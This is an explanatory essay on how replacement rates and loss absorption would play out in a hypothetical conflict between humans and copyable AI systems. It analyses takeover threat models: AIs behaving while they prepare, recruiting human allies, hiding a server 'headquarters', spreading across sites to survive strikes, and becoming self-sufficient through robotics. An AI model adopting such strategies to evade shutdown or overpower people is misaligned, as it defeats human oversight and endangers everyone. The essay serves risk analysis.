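# Replacement Rates and Loss Absorption in a Conflict Between Humans and Copyable AI

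## What attrition means when one side is software

Attrition means wearing down an opponent through losses it cannot replace. In a war of attrition, the side that replaces its losses faster and more cheaply tends to win. Identifying that side is harder in a conflict between humanity and hostile AI systems than in one between two armies, because AI systems are software.

If someone destroys one running copy of an AI model, another can start from the same file within seconds or minutes. Replacing a destroyed data centre takes more than a year, and sometimes close to four. The rate of attrition therefore depends on which of these losses counts as a casualty. The conflict is hypothetical, but the difference in replacement times is real, and a war in 2026 produced a small example of it.

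In early March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the strikes caused outages in banking and payments. By September most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement quoted in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that AWS could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, and was still working on replacements. Customers could move their software because Amazon had spare capacity in other data centres. If every region had been under attack, they would have had no safe hardware on which to run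 their backups.

### Losing, replacing and absorbing

The military historian Trevor Dupuy defined attrition as a reduction in the number of personnel, weapons and equipment, a definition that War on the Rocks' *Setting the Record Straight on Attrition* recommends. By that measure both sides in any war suffer attrition every day, so counting losses does not show who is winning. Fox argues in *A Theory of Attrition* that a military wins when it causes more losses than the enemy can sustain, relative to its own ability to generate and maintain resources.

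A side's replacement rate is how fast it can restore lost fighting strength. Its loss absorption is how much it can lose before it stops functioning or gives up.

Take two armies of 10,000 soldiers, North and South, each losing 1,000 a month. North can train and equip 900 replacements a month, and South only 500. After six months North has 9,400 soldiers and South has 7,000. *The Attritional Art of War*, an essay by Alex Vershinin for the British defence think tank RUSI, advises armies never to let a formation fall below 70% of its strength, and South is already at that limit. After twenty months South has no army left and North has 8,000 soldiers, although each side has lost 20,000.

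Now change one thing. Suppose North's government falls as soon as its losses reach 5,000. North then gives up at the end of month five, with 9,500 soldiers in the field against South's 7,500. The better replacement rate was no help, because North's loss absorption ran out first. (In a real war each side's losses also depend on the size and firepower of the other, which is where the equations of attrition come in.)

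Countries differ widely in the losses they will tolerate. RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) compares about 350 American dead in one week of the Tet Offensive, at the height of the Vietnam War, with more than 300 Russian dead every day in Ukraine, with little effective opposition inside Russia. Russia also has three times Ukraine's population. The commentary nevertheless argues that Ukraine is winning by attrition, because it has learned to kill Russian soldiers faster and is hitting the oil and gas industry that pays for the war. When the commentary was written, it was still unclear whether Moscow would accept defeat. The case is therefore mainly a warning against assuming that the side with the larger reserve will win.

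The idea of giving up may not apply to AI. A software force has no voters or bereaved families, and nobody knows whether it would ever stop fighting while it could still function.

### What it takes to run a model

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Finding these numbers through training is slow and expensive, but afterwards they are stored in files like any other data. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

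A stored copy of the model does no work until a computer loads its weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Each running copy, called an instance, occupies its hardware for as long as it runs. The chips need electricity, cooling, and a network that connects them to each other (a large model spreads across several chips) and to whatever the instance is acting on.

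Cloud companies start and stop instances all the time, so engineers have timed the process closely. The computer first launches the programs that will run the model, then reads the weights from disk into main memory and copies them into GPU memory. Next it compiles the model into code that runs fast on the GPU and sets aside working memory for requests. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a startup time of 74.3 seconds for a small model of 7 billion weights. Loading the weights took only 6.9 seconds, while compilation took 24.4. Much of the remaining time went to preparation that every server repeated with the same result. By doing that preparation once and sharing it, the researchers got small models running in 11 to 21 seconds.

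Bigger models take longer to start. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion weights, 160 seconds at around 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion. The paper's own software cut the wait by a factor of up to 7.2. A small model on a well-prepared server can therefore start in seconds, while a very large one on standard software takes a few minutes.

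All of these measurements start with idle GPUs, though. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, on eight GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Storing a second copy of the model's file takes only some disk space, but running a second instance on the same setup takes eight more GPUs, plus power and cooling for them. Cloud platforms shut down idle models because they tie up GPUs, which Kim and colleagues point out are the most expensive and limited resource in a data center.

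### Four things an AI side could lose

An instance is the easiest loss for the AI side to replace. Companies that serve AI models already treat this loss as a routine fault. When an instance crashes, the system starts another from the stored weights. If the chips have survived, the AI side is back to full strength in minutes.

Losing every stored copy of the weights would be far worse, since no instance of that model could start again unless someone repeated the training. It would also be hard to cause, because spare copies cost so little. The AWS strikes suggest when it can happen. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that customers use as backups for one another. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain reached several zones at once and exceeded what the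 design allowed for. AWS could not restore anything that customers had kept only in that region, though a single backup elsewhere was enough to avoid the loss.

The AI side also depends on hardware, meaning the chips and everything that keeps them working, so an attack can disable a chip without touching it. The strikes on the AWS sites damaged the structures and interrupted the power supply, and fire-fighting caused water damage. A chip that has only lost power works again once somebody restores the supply, but a burnt chip has to be replaced, and if the whole site is destroyed, its owner has to rebuild it.

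The largest AI data centres draw as much power as a small city, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Those in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation (GlobeSt, 2026). Epoch AI allows about 150 days of that for crews to fit out the interior, install the racks of computers and connect the network once the roof is finished. It estimates the cost at roughly $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for the computing equipment. Getting electricity can take longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an average wait of four years in the United States. A rebuilt site might avoid that wait by keeping its old grid connection. These are all peacetime figures, with contractors and chip factories working normally.

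The last kind of loss is that of the robots, drones or other weapons that an AI operates. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, expects that people might hand over control of large numbers of such machines because using AI is profitable. Shooting down a drone need not destroy an AI instance, since the instance steering it can run in a distant data centre. Distance matters little for most present uses because a model takes far longer to process a request than the data takes to cross the globe, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. A drone dodging fire may be an exception. If a machine carries its own chips, destroying it also destroys the instance running on them.

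The AI can copy its software, but a factory still has to build each new drone, just as it would for a human army, so the number a side can build from its resources still matters. According to RUSI, the Soviet Union built eight T-34 tanks for every German Panzer with roughly the same production resources, and the Panzer, though excellent, was not good enough to make up the difference.

### How each side replaces a fighter

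A human soldier takes nearly two decades to grow up and then months to train. According to Vershinin, a new formation needs at least six months of training even when it is made up of reservists who have trained before, and conscripts need longer. Experience takes even longer to gain. A squad leader in the US Army generally has at least three years of service and a platoon sergeant at least seven, and Vershinin dismisses the idea that civilians could do the same job after a three-month course.

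Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would be lethal to humanity, draw the contrast in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Once one trained, "adult" AI exists, its owner can copy it immediately and at minimal expense, but only onto as many computers as are available.

Each side's replacement rate depends on its reserves, so it is misleading to compare the two decades it takes to raise a person with the minutes it takes to copy an AI. A country at war drafts adults who are already alive, and while it has recruits, it can replace losses after months of training. The two decades begin to matter only when it runs out of recruits. An AI side depends on chips in much the same way. While it has idle chips, it can replace an instance in minutes. Once every surviving chip is busy, it has to wait for new hardware,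 however fast it can copy.

The limiting resource is the input that runs out first. It determines how quickly a side can replace its losses, or the largest force it can keep in action at once (its ceiling). Humans might run out of recruits, sergeants, or shells first. An AI side is unlikely to be limited by its model file, because the file can be copied.

AI instances and soldiers are not equivalent units either. One instance can handle dozens of requests at a time (Yuan and colleagues tested bursts of up to 64), and *If Anyone Builds It* itself cautions that an instance is not necessarily comparable to a single person. An instance might do the work of a whole staff or of one mediocre clerk, so comparing the number of instances with the number of soldiers tells us very little until someone specifies what each can do.

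### The assumption, and three views of the contest

All of this assumes an AI side, meaning many AI systems acting together against human control. Karnofsky starts from the same premise and defers the question of why AI systems would do this in order to ask what would happen if they did. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the instances companies run today do not all work together. This section leaves open how likely they are ever to do so against people.

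The assumption does affect the arithmetic. If only some AI systems turned hostile, people could set the others against them, and the chips running those others would count toward the human reserve. Karnofsky considers this hope for a balance of power but thinks coordination among the AIs would defeat it, because the comparison would then be between all the AIs, with everything they control, and all the humans.

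Even under that assumption, people disagree about which losses would decide the conflict. One view is that AI has the larger reserve because it could restore its numbers by copying in minutes, while people need months or decades. Another is that the real reserve is hardware and the people who run it, since copies can't do anything without chips, electricity and maintenance. A third is that one side would win before losses could add up, so neither side's replacement rate would matter much.

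## The view that copying gives AI the larger reserve

Many arguments that AI could overpower humanity depend on it becoming far cleverer than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, imagined a system that could invent new weapons and manipulate people at will. Writing on Cold Takes in 2022, Karnofsky set that possibility aside and considered AI with roughly human abilities, able to do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He concluded that such AIs could still win because there would be so many of them. He asked readers to picture a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. That would worry most people, and he thought the same number of AIs without bodies should worry them too.

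### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky's number is based on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Once training is over, the developer still has all the training chips and can run copies on them.

Engineers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one small piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Karnofsky takes his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", which estimates how much computation human-level AI would need. For a system that arrives around 2036 he assumes 10³⁰ FLOP to train it and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run one copy. The sum is then:

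copies that can run for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year)

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. At that rate, 10³⁰ FLOP could run roughly 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky gives the figure as "several hundred million". He says this is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

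Both inputs are very uncertain. The running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and using the central estimate for that input alone would cut the count to 32 million. But Karnofsky points out that using the report's central figures throughout would raise the count, since they imply a much larger training run. A developer needs more chips for a larger run and can use them to run more copies afterwards.

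The phrase "for about a year each" also needs qualifying, because 10³⁰ FLOP is an amount of computation, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the chips perform it. If training took a year, the same chips could run 317 million copies at once. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that uses much the same method, assumes a training run of 100 days. Chips that fast could run nearly 1.2 billion copies at once.

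A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would use about 50,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. At 2021 prices of roughly a dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP, it would have cost $10 trillion. If current trends continue, such a run will soon be within reach. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of leading language models is growing fivefold a year, a rate that would bring them to 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030. It also reports that the performance a dollar of chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that rate lasted until 2036, the cost would fall to about $56 billion.

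The same kind of calculation can be done for an existing model. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, assumed that GPT-4's training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies chips doing 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. GPT-4 needs about 10¹² FLOP to produce one token (a word or part of a word), so those chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed each copy would produce 10 tokens a second, so the chips could run 300,000 copies at once. Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, guess that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. The method therefore gives sensible figures for real models, but they are around a thousand times smaller than Karnofsky's figure for 2036.

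### More money and better software

Karnofsky treats several hundred million copies as a starting point. The AIs could do paid work and use the earnings to buy or rent more hardware, which might quickly bring their number into the billions. They could also research ways to run more copies on the same hardware, and the extra copies could do more research. He expects this feedback loop could become explosive.

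People disagree about how fast the money loop would run. One commenter on *Counting AGIs* argues that a company with human-level AI would outbid every other customer for cloud computing, because it could turn computing power directly into revenue, until AI was running on most of the world's computers. Another replies that the company's customers would first have to decide to spend the money, and that cloud providers have existing contracts to honour. The essay says that rival companies and security-minded governments would probably keep much of the world's compute out of any one developer's control.

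Most of the growth from the money loop has to happen before people recognise the threat, because few would knowingly rent servers to an enemy in a war. Growth from better software doesn't have this limit, because nobody has to sell the AI anything. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that improved algorithms alone cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance about threefold a year. At that rate, 317 million copies would become about 950 million after one year and nearly 2.9 billion after two, all on the original chips. Hundreds of millions of AI researchers might improve algorithms faster than that, but any chips they used for experiments would be unavailable for running copies.

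### A headquarters safe from shutdown

All these copies would run on servers that people could attack or switch off. Karnofsky acknowledges that if it became obvious to everyone that the AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack the few areas that hold most of the servers and drastically reduce the AIs' numbers.

On his figures, even destroying 99% of the chips might not be enough, because the remaining 1% could still run about 3.2 million copies, more than the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces. An army that lost 99% of its soldiers would no longer be a fighting force. The AI side could absorb far greater losses than an army, provided that people couldn't reach the surviving chips and destroy them in the next round of attacks.

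This is why Karnofsky's argument needs what he calls an "AI headquarters", property the AIs control where they can safely run servers and factories. He thinks people would do most of the preparatory work by building huge numbers of AIs and putting them to work throughout the economy. In the meantime, the AIs would mostly behave. Karnofsky compares them to a population before a revolution, which avoids isolated, doomed attacks on the government until it sees a real chance of winning.

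In this account, AIs might also recruit human allies, some with promises and others with threats. These people could own the AIs' headquarters on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise. As the headquarters grew, it could become dangerous enough that governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The full scale of the threat might stay unclear throughout. The AIs could also divide themselves among several sites, so that losing one would not defeat them.

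According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), training benefits greatly from having all the chips in one data centre, but running a finished model can be spread over many locations much more easily. An AI side that already had a trained model's weights could therefore do without the biggest and most conspicuous sites, at least until it wanted to train a successor.

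People could also try to prevent all this by allowing human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers. Karnofsky doesn't find that reassuring, because a single AI that got loose could make money and expand onto the other computers. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In this version, though, the AI force would start very small, and people would have some time to notice it.

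Karnofsky suggests that a huge population could fit in a relatively small space, possibly underground. On his inputs, an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, could run roughly ten copies at its rated peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a site with 100,000 of these chips could hold a million copies. The full 317 million would need about 32 million chips, more than twenty times the capacity of the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, which is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Chips running a model also fall well short of their peak, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. *Counting AGIs* cites an estimate of about 15% of peak for the H100. A hidden headquarters could therefore perhaps hold as many copies as a city has people, but the several hundred million could not be hidden.

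### What one copy costs to run

The figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is the most open to challenge. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Such models get better results by using more computation on each task. When OpenAI ran o1's successor, o3, at maximum performance on ARC-AGI, a visual puzzle test, a single task cost about $3,000.

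*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post from the weeks after o3's announcement, uses this point to challenge Karnofsky by name. It suggests that leading models might cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected. If the first human-level AIs are that expensive, their developer can't run hundreds of millions of them on the chips that trained them. Forethought considers a milder case in which each task takes 100 times the computation, so the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. The first human-level AI might then cost more than a human worker for a while, which would also stall the money loop.

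Karnofsky's formula shows how much is at stake. The training run stays at 10³⁰ FLOP in every row.

| Running cost per copy | FLOP per second | Copies for a year | Copies on 100,000 H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumption | 10¹⁴ | 317 million | 1 million |
| 10 times higher | 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 100,000 |
| 100 times higher | 10¹⁶ | 3.2 million | 10,000 |
| 1,000 times higher | 10¹⁷ | 317,000 | 1,000 |

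Even in the bottom row, the developer has more copies than Intel or Google had employees, assuming that it keeps every chip. The headquarters is affected more. If each copy needed a thousand times as much computing power, a site of 100,000 chips would hold about as many workers as a large secondary school has pupils, and the force expected to remain after a 99% loss would be about 3,200 copies worldwide.

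Several commenters on the post answered the objection. The writer Gwern argued that a compute-heavy reasoning model is mainly useful for producing training data for the next one. Each problem it solves the slow way becomes an example from which a later model can learn to reach the answer directly, so a compute multiple of 1,000 shrinks to 100, then 10, then less than 1. Another commenter pointed out that a leading lab could stop development work and switch all its compute to running copies. A third questioned the contrast itself, since running a huge number of copies in parallel is also a way to use more computation on a problem. This third reply seems right, though limited. If a copy uses 1,000 times the computation and does the work of a good-sized team, the AI side has fewer copies but isn't necessarily weaker.

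Gwern's forecast has held up fairly well, at least on benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the cost of a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* finds an even steeper fall on a set of unusual programming problems. GPT-4 achieved one score for about $0.60 in June 2023, and a newer model later matched it for $0.0014. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 one model needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems, and by December the newer one needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of small, cheap models,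 which tend to be more brittle in other uses, and that models below some size may not be capable of general work at all.

Over the same period, the best models became more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. Both trends can hold at once, because a given level of ability gets cheaper over time while each year's best models cost more than the previous year's did when new. An AI side would have to choose between running a few copies of its best model and many more copies of older ones.

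A besieged AI would also miss out on part of the fall in prices. Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and some from competition between sellers, and neither helps a side that can't buy anything. The AI would still have the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. A cost multiple of 1,000 disappears in three years if costs fall tenfold a year, but at threefold it takes more than six, and the AI would be under attack during that time. Here the numbers view depends heavily on Karnofsky's research loop, because AIs doing research would have to find savings much faster than people have.

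The money loop depends on whether AI labour is already becoming more expensive than human labour. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examined this question using a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when the model can complete it half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching each horizon by its length to get an hourly wage. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. The AI models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their cheapest, but o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, but warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates.

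A later analysis on LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, used METR's records of individual tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. When leading models succeeded at tasks near their time horizon, they cost about 3% as much as a human, and this share had not risen from one model to the next. Ord's figures were higher because a few very long tasks set the budget, which he then divided by a much shorter horizon. GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10. The task records are the better evidence, although they mainly cover tasks at which models succeed, which are probably the cheaper ones. Even so, costs would have to be many times higher before AI lost its price advantage over people. The objection therefore weakens the money loop less than it weakens the headcount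 argument.

### Whether the number matters

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion to Karnofsky's without relying on his arithmetic. Every copy of an "adult" AI starts fully trained, so they infer on If Anyone Builds It that if an AI became capable enough to take over with a million instances, it would have a million instances soon afterwards. But they give little weight to the number of instances because they doubt that one instance equals one person, and they mention large numbers mainly to say that these would be easy to get if they mattered.

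The case for AI of merely human ability may not depend on hundreds of millions of copies either. That many would be hard to use, because somebody has to divide up the work and keep the copies from getting in one another's way, though AIs could do some of that managing. A lot of research also requires people or machines to build and test successive physical prototypes. Adding a hundred million thinkers does little to speed up that part, and the first developer might have only a year or two before its rivals caught up.

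An AI side would gain more from a secure site and control of some weapons, and governments might provide both even if the AI deceived no one. Two states racing to build human-level AI would each fear theft, sabotage and missile strikes. Each would have good reason to put its AI in a hardened site with its own power supply and a small, isolated staff, and to connect it to drones and other military systems. Such a site would already have most of what Karnofsky's headquarters requires, and a few thousand capable copies might be enough to use it. The copies would still depend on the site's generators, its spare chips and the people who keep both working.

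## The view that hardware and the people who run it are the real reserve

An AI headquarters like the one Karnofsky describes could restart a crashed copy in minutes, but it couldn't make the chip the copy runs on. Making a new AI chip requires a chip factory (a "fab"), companies that make the fab's machines, mines that produce very pure quartz, and power stations, all staffed by people. On the second view, these machines and workers are the AI side's real reserve.

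The argument is strongest against the idea that hostile AI would exterminate people. An AI side that killed the staff of the mines, fabs and power grid would end its own supply of replacements. Its data centres would run until the power failed, and nobody would be left to repair them as parts broke. In an ordinary war each army has its own recruits and factories, so it can kill the enemy's workers without reducing its own supply, but here both sides depend on the same workers. Ajeya Cotra, whose compute estimates Karnofsky used for his headcount, writes in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, that AIs that killed everyone before they could manage without people "would be taking themselves down with us".

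### What AI would have to do without people

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. The population includes its chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry.

To keep running, the AI would have to repair and eventually replace its power plants, buildings and chips. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. It could delay some of this by making its software more efficient and fitting more copies on the same hardware, but Cotra expects those gains to run out.

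Knowing how to do the work isn't enough to pass the test. An AI that understood power stations perfectly might still have too few robots to take over in time if the people running the stations died.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests asking how far output in a sector would fall if all the humans in it stopped work. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. Farms have far more machinery than a thousand years ago, but without farmers the combine harvesters would stand still. She uses "adequacy" for the point when machines alone first produce anything, "parity" for the point when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" for the point when removing the people would increase output.

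In a war of attrition, adequacy means only that the AI side's replacement rate without people is above zero. Suppose it has a million chips, 5% of them fail each year, and its factories can make 10,000 a year without human help. In the first year it loses 50,000 chips and replaces 10,000. Even if nobody attacks it, its stock shrinks towards 200,000, the level at which failures match output.

### Ten years or fifty

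In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, and in her post she says it might take only five. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

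Lee's caution comes from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee can't think of any major hardware breakthrough they needed. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins slowed their spread.

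The longer record of robot forecasts is no better. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) plots decades of them. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister expected one in every Korean household by 2020. Bhamidipaty and colleagues still think general-purpose robots are now coming, largely because AI models not built for robotics have turned out to be good at controlling robots.

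Cotra's forecast similarly depends on what limits today's humanoid robots, which she says aren't very useful. If the main problem is the AI controlling them, better AI could fix it quickly, perhaps in existing robots, but if it is the hardware, engineers have to design and build better bodies. Cotra leans towards the AI as the main problem, while Lee gives more weight to the hardware.

### Robot hands

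Lee first questions whether robots can match the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is just physics, while picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that robot hands might combine several kinds of sensor, as self-driving cars do when they use lidar and radar to make up for imperfect cameras.

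In tests from late 2026, general-purpose AI models controlled a humanoid robot well on some tasks and very poorly on others. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) used a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack across 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

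Astra and Fable had the same simulated body, so the gap between them must come from the brain. Every model failed at the dishes and laundry, so either the hands or the brains could be the cause. An example from RoboColiseum, another simulated test, points to the brain. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. But the same article lists dexterous hands and fine manipulation as a clear weakness of general-purpose models.

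Google DeepMind trains models specifically for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the newest as the company's most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into movement. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. The previous generation's skills were uneven. In results collected in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

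The new model has also worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that it succeeded 96% of the time, but that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their duration or the line's speed. Lee had used a very similar job to explain why factories would keep people: a cheap fixed robot does 90% of the task, and a person brings it the box of parts. A humanoid can now do some of that fetching. But one that fails once in every 25 tries still needs someone nearby, and Lee expects this kind of leftover work to keep people employed.

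Progress in robotics is also speeding up. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system could reliably do rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026, then to 43% three months later. General language models took the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

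These results favour Cotra on the narrower question of brains and bodies. Better models have produced large gains, much faster than Lee's experience with sidewalk robots would suggest. None of these tests shows how long a robot lasts.

### How many robots, and for how long

Lee's second doubt is about durability, which may matter more than the first in a war of attrition. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades in all sorts of conditions if it gets food and rest, and a cut finger heals by itself.

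Cotra says that manufacturers make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and uses 10,000 as a working figure. What that amounts to depends on how long each one lasts:

robots in service = robots built per year × working life in years

If each robot worked for five years, factories making 10,000 a year would sustain a force of 50,000. If each robot's elbow motor wore out after a week, as in one of Lee's examples, and nobody repaired it, the same factories would sustain about 190. Repair therefore matters as much as production, and for now people do the repairs.

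Cotra asks whether it would be right to extrapolate once production of good enough robots was doubling every year. If 10,000 were built in the first year, annual doubling would give about 5 million in the tenth year and 10 million over the decade. The total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Lee allows ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, so they roughly agree on the pace of manufacturing but disagree about whether today's robots count as the start. Lee agrees that a learning curve makes costs predictable once mass production has begun, but thinks nobody can predict when robots will become durable enough for it to start.

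He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. Cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Cotra also considers a route that doesn't depend on humanoid robots. A highly intelligent AI might direct laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves, and so skip most of heavy industry. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades to develop. If Cotra is right about this route, counting robots would give people little warning.

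### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a given machine needs to avoid a certain fault, and much of this has never been written down. An AI that had read every textbook would lack this knowledge too.

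Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on this work, because replacing scarce specialists is profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rediscover how to do it by reading existing material, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

Lee questions the profit motive for automating fabs, since most routine work there is probably automated already and the staff are there for when a machine breaks. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, can supply, so anything that helps build and staff new fabs is valuable. Her argument seems stronger than Lee's on chip factories. Collier's question about everything further upstream is harder to answer, because thousands of suppliers make parts and materials for the fabs, and few of them have as much to gain from automation.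 Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, so this part of her case again depends on the robots.

Learning by trial and error also takes time and ruins equipment. In peacetime an operator can buy replacements, but an AI side that had already lost its suppliers would be using up machines it couldn't yet replace.

### How many people AI still needs

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants someone to map all of AI production, job by job, and track how the number of people needed falls.

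She thinks it could fall very low well before AI is fully self-sufficient. Millions of robots might do most of the physical work while a few thousand people did the rest. Lee doesn't believe this, because the remaining work is scattered all over the world. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, and someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the machines there can't do the job. Even if robots did 99% of each job, the remaining 1% would require a lot of people, possibly tens of millions.

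They disagree less about skill. Lee accepts that people wearing cameras and earpieces could do the physical work while AI told them exactly what to do, perhaps a decade or more before robots replace them. He hopes nobody would put up with it. The possibility weakens the hardware view even if the number of workers stays high, because a worker who only follows instructions is much easier to replace than a fab engineer with twenty years' experience.

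### What people could demand

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a model of bargaining over resources to examine how much people would gain from being needed. If humans and AI fail to agree, cooperation ends, and they may or may not fight.

People get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the rest. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without people. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing alone, to 1, where it doesn't need people at all. The loss that people could inflict on the AI in a conflict is γ, measured as a fraction of everything the AI could produce at full strength. In the basic case, the AI doesn't care about people at all.

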